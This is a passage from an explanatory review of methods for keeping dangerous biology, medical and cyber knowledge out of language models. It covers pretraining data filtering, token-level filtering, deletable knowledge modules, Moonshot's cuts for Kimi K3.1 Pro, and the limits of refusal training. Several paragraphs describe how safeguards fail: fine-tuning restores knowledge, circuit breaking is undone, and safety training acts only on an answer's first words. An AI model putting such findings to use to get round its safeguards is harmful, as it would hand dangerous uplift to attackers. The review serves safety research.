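A developer could instead try to keep the base model from ever acquiring the dangerous knowledge, which would leave attackers little to recover in either version. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They used a two-stage filter to remove documents about biology that could contribute to a weapon. The first stage flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was fewer than 10% of documents. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents, using less than 1% of the computing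 needed to train the model. For the strictest filter, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test of such knowledge without having the knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore used only questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

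The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as methods applied after pretraining did. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that models trained only on safe text can be less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to the kind of harm. A model can learn to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests from almost any large body of text, because neither depends on precise facts. Technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents has a real effect. If they are right, filtering is best suited to preventing harmful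 technical instructions and would do little about propaganda or extremist writing.

However, a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one a scientific abstract that contained the answer to a question, it usually answered correctly. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents. They argue that a filtered model with a search tool offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. That may be too optimistic, because much of the uplift for novices in the biology trials seems to have come from finding and explaining public information, which a filtered model with a search tool might still do.

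A weaker form of filtering had much less effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but the model's biology scores were still about what one would expect from its general ability, based on a comparison with OpenAI's o4-mini, which may have differed in other ways. Half of a large body of biology text is probably still enough for a model to learn from.

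In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) marked individual tokens for filtering rather than whole documents. If a document about farming contains one sentence on a virus, a document filter must keep or discard the entire document. Rathi and Radford instead either kept the model from learning to predict the marked tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the rest of biology.

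The slowdown from filtering is how many times as much computing a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 when blanks replaced the marked tokens. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects stayed about the same. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

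Token filtering also worked well with refusal training. After the same training, models with blanked tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Models trained on filtered documents had trouble telling the two kinds of question apart. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse medical questions in general, but it would not let a model refuse questions on one specialty while answering those on another.

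Even a small rise in labeling errors made the filter much less effective. Much larger models might also learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses. The filter's effect tended to grow with model size, which is encouraging, but the models tested were hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones.

Filtering also denies the knowledge to legitimate researchers. Roland and colleagues tried to avoid this by storing each dangerous subject in a removable part of the model. For each subject, they added a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module learns from it, while the rest of the model learns less or nothing. Deleting the module then removes most of the knowledge.

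The main test used a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was similarly hard to restore. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, a single training run yields 16 possible versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. When half of the training data had no labels, the modules also isolated the dangerous subjects better than filtering did.

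The approach worked in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the larger ones still predicted text on the removed subjects better than the smaller ones. A developer could in principle publish a model without its virology module and host the complete version for vetted laboratories, but this is still some way off. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. The tests measured how well models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks, and nobody has yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. Some dangerous abilities may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

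### Removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking may be one of those abilities, judging by a much larger model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot announced it in October 2026 as an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. It scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with the cyber-related data.

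The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it could still do most of them. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. This is probably because exploiting a flaw draws on the same understanding of code as fixing one. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so some hacking knowledge may have carried over from before the cuts.

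Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing a model that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is more modest than removing the ability. By Moonshot's count, an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version fell below it. The cuts probably kept Moonshot from releasing the strongest open-weight hacking model at the time, but anyone who wants a stronger one can download DeepSeek's.

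### What one developer's refusals can achieve

The argument for refusal training is that it stops people who ask directly and give up when refused. The most cautious models refuse nearly all direct harmful requests. If most would-be misusers give up that easily, refusals stop most attempts. But nobody has published a good estimate of what share do, and those people may also be the least likely to carry out a difficult attack.

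Anthropic acknowledges that refusals and classifiers leave the model's knowledge unchanged, so a determined attacker may still reach it. Rathi and Radford likewise argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. This is consistent with evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. Even shallow safety training can protect a hosted model fairly well when the attacker cannot access the parameters and there are other safeguards, but it does much less for a model that the attacker has downloaded.

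According to SecureBio, strong safeguards on a hosted model offer "little practical security" if people can freely download a capable model that answers the same questions. No single developer can solve this problem. Even the best open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and hosted models are only about four months ahead in ability. The British institute estimates a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

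This argument is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. It is weaker for new abilities, because a hosted model's safeguards are the main thing keeping those from the public until open-weight models catch up. The delay gives software companies, for example, some time to find and fix flaws, but it may be short. In April 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its easier simulated network. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, though in only one of ten attempts. If open-weight models also lag by four to seven months on Zero Energy, one could match the new OpenAI models there between April and July 2027, counting from the institute's December report.
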